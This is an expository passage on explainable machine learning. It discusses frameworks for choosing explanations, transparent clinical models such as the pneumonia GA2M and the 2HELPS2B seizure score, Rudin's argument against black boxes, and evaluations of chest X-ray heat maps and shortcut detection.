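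They also warn against assuming that a decision tree meets the highest demands. If an outcome occurs whenever one measurement exceeds another, the true boundary is diagonal. An ordinary tree splits on one input at a time, so it can only approximate that boundary with a staircase of many small rules. Together, these rules obscure the simple pattern, even though each one is readable.

These categories have no tests for deciding whether a system belongs in them. They are also easy to confuse. Sheh and Monteath themselves swap the labels "depth" and "scope" in their passage on accident investigation and legal compliance.

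Obaidi and colleagues developed a guideline for wording requirements so that a developer can build what a requirement describes and a tester can check it. They collected candidate properties of a good requirement from the literature and three interviews, and 20 practitioners ranked these properties. The guideline has ten properties. For example, a requirement should describe only one thing, contain a measurable criterion, and name the person concerned, the trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected result.

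They built the guideline into a tool in which a language model drafts a requirement, scores it on each property and suggests revisions. Six practitioners wrote three requirements each by hand and then three with the tool. The average time fell 23.5%, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. Since everyone worked by hand first, practice may account for part of the gain. Ratings by eighteen developers showed no significant difference in quality between the two sets of requirements.

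The guideline leaves out correctness and fit with the audience, although the practitioners had ranked correctness among the most important properties. Obaidi and colleagues explain that nobody can judge either correctness or fit from the text alone. A requirement can therefore satisfy all ten properties and still specify the wrong explanation.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three ways of testing how good an explanation is. In one of them, application-grounded evaluation, real users carry out their real task. If the explanation is for doctors making a diagnosis, researchers check whether the doctors make fewer errors with it. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such studies to compare the explanations with ones written by people, to show how much a good explanation can help.

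A human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task, often with lay people. Participants might see an input and an explanation and have to predict the model's output, or say what would have to change to get a different output. These evaluations are cheaper and suit general questions, such as which format people understand best under time pressure.

In a functionally grounded evaluation, researchers calculate a stand-in for quality, such as the depth of a decision tree, instead of running an experiment with people. This makes sense if earlier studies with people have shown that the stand-in is good, or if such an experiment would be unethical.

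The quicker tests thus depend on somebody having done the slower ones. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language-processing models, reports that researchers in the field rarely carry out application-grounded evaluations because they take a long time and each applies to only one use. The quicker tests can also mislead. Liao and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people's success at predicting a model's output was a poor guide to how well they would do on a real task.

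The frameworks themselves do not meet this standard. Obaidi and colleagues timed people writing requirements, and Liao and colleagues collected ratings, but neither group tested whether the intended users made better decisions.

### A sepsis alert for ward nurses

In this invented example, a hospital wants to alert ward nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The candidate models are a points score based on six readings and a tree ensemble with 60 inputs. When both produce the same number of alerts, the points score catches 76 of every 100 cases and the ensemble catches 80. After an alert, the nurse has a minute or two to decide whether to repeat the measurements, call a doctor or carry on as before.

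Under the framework of Markus and colleagues, the nurse has two reasons for wanting an explanation. She has to justify the call to the doctor, and she wants to check that the alert does not come from a bad reading, such as one from a slipped sensor. If the hospital considers explainability essential, step 1 leads to the points score. If it considers it only somewhat important, step 2 depends on whether four more cases in every 100 make the ensemble "substantially" better. The framework gives no threshold, so the hospital has to decide. Suppose it chooses the ensemble.

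In step 3, the nurse's two reasons lead to different methods. To justify the call, she should get a feature attribution, such as a note that breathing rate, temperature and blood pressure raised the score most. To check the alert, she should get a surrogate, such as a small tree that imitates the ensemble. She has no time to study a tree beside the bed, so she should get the attribution. The argument about time comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim, not from the three steps. They list the time available among the factors that may determine what explanation people need.

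The hospital looks up decision support in Liao and colleagues' ratings and gets a list of properties. The alert should show how likely it is to be right and state what its explanation leaves out. The explanation should be faithful to the model, be easy to understand, answer follow-up questions and help the nurse decide what to do.

Under both approaches, the nurse does not need a complete account of the model, but the committee that audits the alert before its launch needs fidelity and completeness. Markus and colleagues would give the committee a transparent model or, failing that, a surrogate.

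They differ on uncertainty, which is not among the four properties that Markus and colleagues weigh. If only three in ten alerts precede sepsis, a nurse who sees just the attribution learns that three readings look bad, but not that most such alerts are false. The ratings, however, do not help the hospital choose between the points score and the ensemble.

The hospital can combine the two answers into requirements worded as Obaidi and colleagues recommend. One requirement might be that when an alert appears, the screen shows the nurse the three readings that raised the score most, each with its value and time. A separate requirement might be that the screen shows how many of the last 100 alerts at that score preceded sepsis. A tester can check both in an afternoon, but only nurses can show whether this is the right information.

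### Are the lists too general to decide anything?

There is a good case that they are. Imrie and colleagues give regulators every type of explanation they describe. Step 2 of Markus and colleagues depends on the word "substantially", which they do not quantify.

Even numerical ratings may give little basis for choosing between explanations. Liao and colleagues suggest using their ratings as weights, by scoring an explanation on each property, multiplying each score by the property's rating for the task, and adding up the results. Suppose the hospital scores its two post-hoc explanations from 1 to 5 on the five properties in the table, in the order shown. The attribution gets 3, 1, 3, 5 and 4, and the surrogate tree gets 3, 5, 4, 2 and 2, so both average 3.2. The attribution scores higher with the weights for decision support (3.28 to 3.13), and the tree scores higher with the weights for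 auditing (3.28 to 3.10).

The weights lead to different explanations for the nurse and the auditor, as they should, but the margins are tiny. If a scorer gives the tree 3 for comprehensibility instead of 2, its score for decision support rises to 3.34 and it ranks first for both users. The choice of explanation can therefore depend more on who assigns the scores than on the task.

Despite this objection, the lists are useful for ruling options out. If the points score had also caught 80 cases, step 2 would have eliminated the ensemble. The time limit eliminated the surrogate tree for the nurse, and the insurer would have avoided a failed project by asking about computing time. The lists cannot rank the options that remain, because the ranking depends on how people perform with each one.

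Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed collecting this information in a large table, with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and people's measured performance in the cells. With enough cells filled, researchers could predict which methods would suit a new task. Each cell requires a study with real users, like the experiments researchers have run with fraud analysts. The hospital could fill two cells by showing its nurses past alerts. Half the nurses would see only the attribution, and the other half would also see how often such alerts are right. The hospital would then count the false alerts each group passed on to a doctor and the true ones it dismissed.

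## Pneumonia risk: the case for a transparent model

The hospital in the sepsis example had to choose between a transparent points score and a slightly more accurate ensemble. In the mid-1990s, researchers on a pneumonia project faced a similar choice and rejected their most accurate model. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe that decision in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* and reanalyze the project's data with a newer kind of transparent model.

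The project aimed to predict a pneumonia patient's probability of death before a doctor decided whether to admit them. High-risk patients would go into hospital, while low-risk patients would go home with antibiotics and call if they didn't feel better (Caruana, 2017). Treating low-risk patients at home saves money and is safer for them, because hospitals are dangerous, especially for people with weak immune systems.

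The researchers compared several types of model by AUC, a common measure of accuracy. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On one dataset, a neural network reached 0.86, while logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, reached 0.77. The researchers still judged the network too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

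### A true pattern that would have harmed patients

Another candidate was a set of rules learned from the data. The rules were less accurate than the network, but people could read them. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The models predicted death from facts about the patient, so they linked asthma to a lower risk of death that was due to intensive care.

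A hospital that acted on this prediction would have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had kept them alive. Measuring accuracy on test data could not reveal this danger, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients. Linking asthma with survival therefore made the model's predictions for the test patients more accurate.

The researchers knew several ways to correct how the network handled asthma, such as removing asthma as an input or retraining the network without asthmatic patients. They rejected the network because they could not tell what else was wrong with it. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually intensive care, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had picked up the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the negative weight and change it.

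Post-hoc feature attribution, which was not available to the project, might well have exposed the asthma pattern in the network. But each attribution explains only one prediction, so the reviewers could have missed a pattern that affected only a few patients, and they were worried about unknown patterns of this kind.

### Reading and editing one curve

Caruana and colleagues used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 10.86% had died. Each record had 46 inputs, including age, medical history, blood tests and findings from a chest X-ray. They trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

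Their transparent model is a generalised additive model with pairwise terms, or GA2M. An ordinary linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight, so if age raises the risk, every extra year raises it by the same amount. A generalised additive model replaces the weight with a curve, which can stay flat up to 50 and then climb. The pairwise terms cover combinations of two inputs, such as age and cancer. The formula is:

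g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The outcome y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p. The function g converts p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The baseline β₀ is the same for everyone, each fⱼ is the curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of inputs, which the developers display as a heat map. The learning algorithm fits the single-input curves first, then ranks all 1,035 pairs by how much of the remaining error each explains, and keeps the best. The pneumonia model has 46 curves and ten surfaces, for a total of 56 terms.

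To read a curve, a doctor finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis and reads the points off the vertical one. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. Being 86 years old adds 0.35 and a fever above 41.5 °C adds about 1. If every other term is zero, the total is −0.85, and the predicted risk is 1 / (1 + e^0.85), or about 30%.

Suppose this patient also has asthma and the asthma term subtracts 0.3 (an invented figure), lowering her predicted risk from 30% to 24%. A doctor who knows why the term is negative can set it to zero, returning the risk to 30%, or change it to +0.3, raising the risk to 37%. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not shift predictions overall.

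Deciding how much risk a redrawn term should assign takes medical judgement. The records show how asthmatic patients fared with the care they received, but contain little information about how they would have fared at home.

The curves exposed other problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the cause was again earlier and more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data contained no heart rates in that range. Whoever recorded the data had apparently treated those rates as normal and entered zero, which was the value for 91% of the patients.

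Transparency also makes it easy to read too much into a curve. The risk jumps slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement and changes in health insurance might explain the first jump, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. But they warn that such details may come from chance or from correlations with other inputs.

The GA2M was also the most accurate of the five models compared on these data, with an AUC of 0.858. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.846, LogitBoost, which combines many simple models, reached 0.849, and logistic regression reached 0.843. The 1990s neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would put it roughly level with the GA2M.

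A second test shows the limits of this kind of transparency. Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on 195,901 hospital patients to predict readmission within 30 days. The model had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to review in full, so they sorted the terms by their contribution to an individual patient's risk. For a patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top terms were mostly counts of earlier hospital stays, including 19 in the past year. Such a list reflects the model exactly and is useful for understanding one case. But a reviewer who sees only these lists could miss a pattern like the asthma one, as could a reviewer who sees only feature attributions.

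### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018) makes a general argument from cases like this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her examples include COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again.

1. A post-hoc explanation cannot match a black box everywhere. If it did, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are.
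2. An explanation can match the predictions and still give the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only inputs that are correlated with race, such as age and criminal history.
3. Transparency often costs little or no accuracy when the data are tables of meaningful inputs. In a project on electrical failures in New York City, Rudin found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results let her team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more.
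4. A limited set of records usually allows many different models to be almost equally accurate. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model.
5. Developers of high-stakes systems should therefore look for that simple model instead of explaining a complicated one.

The first two steps are strong against surrogate models, but they don't apply to every post-hoc method. A counterfactual can be exactly true without reproducing the rest of the model, as in Khouna and colleagues' work on tree ensembles.

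Rudin also objects that counterfactuals do not help people combine a prediction with facts the model lacks. COMPAS does not factor in how serious the current crime is. A judge who could read the model would see this omission and adjust for it, but a counterfactual, which shows which change would have lowered the score, does not reveal it.

Step 4 is a conjecture about what datasets are usually like, and Rudin presents it as one. In *Trade-offs between fairness and interpretability*, however, Agarwal proves that within his formal framework, some more complex classifier improves on every simple one in both accuracy and fairness. The two claims are compatible, because the improvement may be too small to matter or to detect in the available data. The practical question is how large the improvement is on a particular task.

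### A recidivism rule list

Rudin's best-known example of a simple alternative is a model that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. An algorithm called CORELS produced it from records in Broward County, Florida.

| Order | Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| If | aged 18 to 20 and male | Arrest |
| Otherwise, if | aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences | Arrest |
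| Otherwise, if | more than three prior offences | Arrest |
| Otherwise | | No arrest |

CORELS looks for the rule list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases to earn its place. The search took less than a minute for the Florida data, and it guarantees that no other rule list does better by this measure.

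COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. According to Rudin, the two models have similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions on the Florida data. COMPAS's long questionnaire gives people more chances to make mistakes. If each of 130 answers has an independent 1% chance of being entered wrongly, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error.

The rule list is also open to criticism in a way that COMPAS is not, because anyone can see its rules. It predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no prior offences. Transparency does not make that rule fair, but it lets a defence lawyer challenge it.

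The comparison is limited evidence against complex models. COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and Rudin writes that it would probably count as interpretable if the company published it. The example shows that a secret model is not always better than a public one, but we can infer little from it about what a court would lose by giving up a modern tree ensemble.

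Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate transparent model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) proposes a stricter rule: the deployer must prove that no such model exists. It predicts that black boxes would then rarely or never qualify.

That burden of proof is probably too heavy. CORELS can show that no better rule list exists, but its guarantee does not cover points scores, additive models or model types not yet invented. Rudin's weaker proposal is more workable. It would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate transparent methods were on the same task. This resembles the second step of Markus and colleagues' framework, except that organisations would have to publish the result.

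### A seizure score for hospital patients

Critically ill patients often have seizures, and more than 75% of the time doctors cannot detect them by watching the patient, according to the University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health's *New clinical tool identifies patients likely to have seizures*. Finding them requires an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Long recordings are costly, and where equipment is scarce, monitoring one patient for longer can leave another unmonitored.

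In *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients* (2017), Struck, Ustun, Rudin and colleagues developed a points score called 2HELPS2B to show which patients need a long EEG recording. They used 5,427 recordings from 4,772 patients at three American hospitals.

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |
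| Periodic or rhythmic discharges on one side of the brain, or independent periodic discharges on both | 1 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 |
| Isolated discharges of a type associated with epilepsy | 1 |
| Any periodic or rhythmic pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| "Plus" features, which are additional features of a periodic or rhythmic pattern | 1 |

The total determines the estimated risk of a seizure within 72 hours and how long to record. QxMD's *2HELPS2B Score* gives the recording times that keep the risk of missing a seizure below 5%.

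| Score | Seizure risk | Recording time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1 hour |
| 1 | 12% | 12 hours |
| 2 | 27% | 24 hours |
| 3 | 50% | 24 hours |
| 4 | 73% | 24 hours |
| 5 | 88% | 24 hours |
| 6 or 7 | over 95% | 24 hours |

A patient with an earlier seizure and isolated discharges scores 2, so the estimated risk is 27% and the recording should last at least 24 hours. The arithmetic is the same as in the pneumonia model. The published risks match a formula in which the log odds are the score minus 3, so each point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7.

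The score had an AUC of 0.819 and an average calibration error of 2.7%. Struck explained to The Hospitalist that this means the actual share of patients with seizures in each risk group differed from the prediction by an average of 2.7%. *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) then tested the score on a separate group of patients. The calibration error among these 2,111 patients was 4.0%, according to Vera Health's *2HELPS2B Score*, but a somewhat larger error on new patients is normal.

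*Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* describes a system of three hospitals that has since added the score to EEG reports to guide how long monitoring should last. The score does not apply to some patients, including those who have had a cardiac arrest.

These results show that a model whose score can be added up by hand can estimate risk well. They do not rule out that an opaque model would do better, nor do they show that patients recover better when their doctors use the score.

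### The work behind a simple model

A seizure score is easy to add up because a specialist has already done the harder work of reading the EEG. Five of its six items are EEG patterns that take training to recognise. The score makes the final calculation transparent, but identifying the patterns still depends on human judgement.

A common objection to Rudin's programme is that transparent models are hard to build, and she accepts part of it. Such models need meaningful inputs, which take expertise to define, and finding the best short model is often a harder computing problem than fitting a black box. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a medical score by hand. Rudin answers that analysts' time is worth spending to avoid a flawed model in a high-stakes decision, but admits that many organisations have nobody with the necessary training.

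Better algorithms can reduce the work of preparing data. In the original pneumonia project, medical experts divided age and the other continuous inputs into ranges (ten for age) so that methods such as logistic regression could use them. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GA2M these ranges, its AUC was about 0.01 lower than when it learned curves from the raw values.

Images are harder because a single pixel has no meaning an expert could name. Rudin's alternative is a network that compares parts of an image with typical parts of its training images and bases its prediction on the similarities.

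### How large is the accuracy gap?

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, measured the gap on two public-policy tasks. One was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail their final year, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which of 21,613 houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect. Bell and colleagues assumed that the school could tutor a quarter of the students and the assessors could inspect a quarter of the houses.

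They trained three opaque models and four transparent ones on each task. Accuracy in the table is the share of all predictions that were correct. Precision is the share of positive predictions that were correct, counting only the quarter of cases with the highest scores. It matters more when resources are limited. The first two rows come from Caruana and colleagues.

| Task | Measure | Best transparent model | Best opaque model |
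|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | AUC | 0.858 | 0.849 |
| Readmission within 30 days | AUC | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| Students at risk of failing | Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Students at risk of failing | Precision | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| House prices | Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| House prices | Precision | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Five of the six rows support Rudin, with differences of 0.01 or less, but the last does not. Among the positive predictions in the top quarter, the best opaque model was correct for about 85 of every 100 houses and the best transparent model for about 78. The best opaque and transparent models differed by only 0.01 in overall accuracy, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed this gap.

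Transparent models also differ in how well they perform. On the students' data, logistic regression had a precision of 0.77, compared with only 0.58 for a decision tree. Poor results from one small tree are therefore little evidence against transparent models in general.

The clinical comparisons in the table date from 2015 and the others from 2022, and neither study tested newer opaque models for tabular data, such as networks pretrained on many datasets. The two clinical results show that the gap between transparent and opaque models can be close to zero, but they do not establish its size today. A hospital can determine its own gap only by training both kinds of model on its own data and comparing them on the measure that fits its decision.

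### When people misread simple models

Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understand transparent models better, in a study of 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. Each participant saw one opaque model, a random forest with or without SHAP attributions, and one transparent model, either a decision tree or a linear model. Participants had to predict the model's output for a student or house and name the model's most important input overall.

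Neither task showed a significant difference between opaque and transparent models as groups. Participants in both fields rated the transparent models as more confusing.

People had the most trouble with the decision tree on the second task. Of the 76 people in real estate who saw it, 30 named one input as the most important, 24 another and 20 a third. With the linear model, 71 of 84 people gave the same answer. Many who saw the tree chose the input in its top question or in a question near the end, although the instructions included information about which inputs mattered most.

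Bell and colleagues' results do not quite support their conclusion that an opaque model may be both the most accurate and the easiest to understand. On house prices, the random forest that participants saw had a precision of 0.78, the same as the decision tree. The model with a precision of 0.85 was XGBoost, a different tree ensemble that no participant saw.

The participants who saw the random forest, a black box, also received a summary of the overall importance of its inputs. That summary contained what they needed for the second task. This suggests that a clear summary can be easier to use than a full diagram or formula.

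Neither task required participants to find a fault in a model. A person could correctly predict that the pneumonia model would rate an asthmatic patient as low-risk without asking whether that rating was safe. Bell and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against expecting end users to understand a tree or a formula, but they do little to weaken the case for transparency when reviewing a model.

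### The audience for the pneumonia model

The pneumonia model's transparency helped its developers, and the medical experts who could check it with them, decide whether it was safe to use. They needed to see every pattern it had learned, recognise the dangerous ones and change them, which took time, knowledge of pneumonia and some knowledge of statistics. Sokol and Vogt observe that calling a model interpretable often assumes a reader with such technical and medical expertise, which leaves out other audiences.

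An admitting doctor might benefit from a sorted list of the terms behind one patient's risk, but Caruana and colleagues did not test whether such a list improves decisions. A patient about to go home would get little from 56 terms measured in log odds. The patient benefits only indirectly, if someone else has already read the asthma curve.

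## Chest X-rays: heat maps and what they show

Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model had 46 inputs, which a doctor could check one by one. A chest X-ray reduced to 320 by 320 pixels gives a model 102,400 inputs. A transparent model could assign each pixel a weight or a curve, but a doctor would have nothing to check it against, because the same pixel may show a rib in one patient, lung in another and the edge of the heart in a third.

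An image model has to learn its own features. A convolutional neural network does this in layers, where early layers respond to edges and spots and later ones to larger patterns. DenseNet-121, which researchers often use for chest X-rays, ends with 1,024 unnamed features.

Simplifying only the model's last step does not solve the problem. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, fed 1,024 ready-made features of this kind into a logistic regression. Its weights are as uninformative as those in Sokol and Vogt's sum over embeddings, and it performed no better on X-rays from new hospitals than the full network did.

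Most developers keep the network and add a heat map. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) describes a Thai system that still does this, on the grounds that a map lets radiologists verify a result faster and helps them trust it.

### How Grad-CAM draws a map

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, is one of the two standard methods for chest X-rays. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, apply it to DenseNet-121 in these steps:

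1. The network processes the X-ray. Its last convolutional layer produces a grid of 10 by 10 cells for each of the 1,024 features. The number in a cell is the strength of that feature in that part of the image.
2. The software takes one finding, such as fluid around the lung, and calculates a gradient for every cell. The gradient is how much the score for that finding would rise if the number in the cell rose slightly.
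3. It averages the gradients over each grid. Every feature now has one weight, which is positive if the feature counts towards the finding and negative if it counts against it.
4. It multiplies each grid by its weight and adds up the 1,024 results.
5. It sets negative values to zero, stretches the 10 by 10 grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

As a formula, the heat at position (u, v) is

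L(u, v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(u, v))

where Aₖ is the grid for feature k and αₖ is its weight. An invented network with two features and four cells shows the arithmetic. The weights are 0.4 and −0.2.

| Part of the image | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Weighted sum | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Upper right | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Lower left | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lower right | 5 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

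The map is bright at the lower right. It is coarse, since each cell of the real grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, and it doesn't show what feature 1 is.

The weighted sums add up to 1.2. In a network like DenseNet-121, which averages each grid before its final weighted sum, this total always equals the score for the finding, apart from a constant. The map spreads that score over the picture, so it shows as much evidence for a confident mistake as for a confident correct answer.

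### Scrambling the network

A heat map that describes a network should change when the network is badly damaged. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested several methods this way in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

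Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, hardly changed when the weights were randomised. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. For some other methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after several layers were randomised, although the map's underlying values had changed. People who judge these maps by eye could easily mistake a scrambled network for a working one.

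*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that whether a method passes the sanity checks depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation also passed when the images were constructed so that only one of several objects determined the label.

Chapagai and colleagues ran the first test on chest X-rays in 2026. Randomising only the final layer made the new Grad-CAM maps almost unrelated to the old ones, with an average correlation of 0.03 for DenseNet-121. Grad-CAM therefore depends on what the network has learned, but this is a minimum requirement, and a map that meets it can still be a poor guide to the disease.

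### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

In the best-known comparison with radiologists, Saporta and colleagues (2022) tested seven heat-map methods on ten findings. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), which reuses their images to test language models, describes the design. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for each finding. Three others independently marked the same X-rays, which showed how closely experts agree. A heat map counted as a hit if its brightest point fell inside the reference outline.

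Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its hit rate was on average about 29% lower than the radiologists'. It did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. The network recognised pacemakers, tubes and other devices almost perfectly (AUC 0.969), but the map's brightest point was on the device only 36% of the time. Either the map was wrong about which part of the image the network used, or the network was using something other than the device. Comparing the map with outlines cannot show which. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that the team concluded heat maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

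The gap persists in 2026. On 520 findings from the same collection, Chapagai and colleagues measured a hit rate of 0.575 for DenseNet-121 and 0.381 for a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, compared with 0.888 for the radiologists. Results varied widely by finding, with DenseNet-121 scoring 0.964 for enlarged hearts at one hospital and 0.053 for thickening of the lung's lining at another site.

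Even the high scores can be misleading, because the heart is always in roughly the same place. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, drew a box around the hot area of each map and compared it with boxes of the same size in other positions, such as the centre of the image. For enlarged hearts, a box in a fixed position scored perfectly. Grad-CAM and its predecessor, class activation mapping, beat the best of these uninformed boxes on only two to four of seven findings in one dataset and two of eight in another. Radiologists beat them on four to seven, which shows that the test is difficult but can be passed.

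Qiu also built a method, PACE, whose boxes overlapped better with the radiologists'. It combines the classifier's map with one from a second network trained without diagnoses. When Qiu covered parts of the X-ray and measured how the classifier's score changed, PACE was the least faithful of the three methods. A heat map can locate disease better while reflecting the model's computation less accurately, so a hospital that chooses a product by how sensible its heat maps look may be choosing the less faithful explainer.

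Networks sometimes attend to something other than the disease. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), experts graded 116 maps of another kind, which show the network's internal attention weights. They rated 54.3% clinically acceptable. Another 26.7% missed the disease completely, mostly because the network had attended to a pacemaker lead or other hardware.

### Can a map reveal a wrong prediction?

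A radiologist looking at a single X-ray has no reference outline to compare the heat map with, so the map is useful as a safeguard only if it looks different when the network is wrong. Developers often test something easier. Clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 heat maps from *PulmoX-Net*, a recent chest X-ray classifier, at an average of 4.39 out of 5, but the network had classified all 100 images correctly. These ratings don't show whether the maps for misclassified images would have looked less plausible.

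Chapagai and colleagues tested for that difference. They trained their two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and evaluated 303,768 decisions by each, at the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive findings were false alarms.

Plausibility was measured as the share of the heat that fell on the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest occupied. If the chest fills half the image and receives 80% of the heat, the result is 1.6. For DenseNet-121, the typical value was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong findings.

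At the NIH, a correct finding had a more plausible map than a false alarm 48% of the time, which is about chance. The network's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the threshold for reporting a finding, was higher for the correct finding 65% of the time. In Hanoi, plausibility did better (62%) but still worse than confidence (69%). A detector tuned at the NIH to use both did worse in Hanoi than one that used confidence alone, because more plausible maps had gone with slightly more errors at the NIH. Across all sites, the data rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 in AUC from adding the maps to a detector tuned before it moved to a new site.

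In Hanoi, 56.6% of the findings DenseNet-121 reported were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most plausible heat maps reduced it only to 50.3%.

This measure is crude because it records whether the heat is on the chest, not whether it is on the disease. A radiologist might learn more from the same map, but Chapagai and colleagues did not test any radiologists. Their result weakens the usual reassurance that the model "is looking at the lungs", because the heat was usually on the lungs when the model was wrong too.

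### How developers found the COVID-19 shortcuts

Heat maps have been more useful for examining a whole model. Early in the pandemic, several teams announced networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a network using the same kind of data. Many of the 408 positive images were cropped from scientific publications, while the negative images came from a single American hospital. Any difference between the two sources, even one irrelevant to medicine, would perfectly separate positive from negative images.

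The network did well on new images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then investigated why in three stages.

They first computed heat maps with Expected Gradients, which compares an X-ray with a set of reference images and adds up the gradients along the path between the X-ray and each reference. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the diaphragm, the edges of the image, arrows and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

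Next they trained a second system to redraw negative X-rays to look like positive ones. It changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also the side markers and the borders.

Finally, the researchers edited the X-rays by hand. In one pair of images, moving the side marker from the positive X-ray to the negative one raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 about a millionfold. Moving the negative X-ray's marker to the positive one divided the odds by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. The heat maps had suggested that the network relied on the markers, and these edits provided evidence that it did.

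In a less encouraging experiment, reported in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately planted shortcuts in the training images. They pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty, so that a network for estimating bone age learned to use the tag. Other networks learned to use a striped pattern or a blurred background.

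The maps could reveal the tag when the researchers knew about it and computed maps for X-rays that carried it. A developer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at X-rays without it, and on those images the maps did not reliably separate the faulty networks from sound ones. Blur was hard to detect even for someone looking for it. Some maps also highlighted a planted cue when the network did not use it, which could lead a developer to try to fix a fault that doesn't exist.

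Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of the three kinds of explanation helped them unless they were warned about the shortcut. Even then, only a concept-based test helped, and only for visible cues. The experiments did not include Grad-CAM, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

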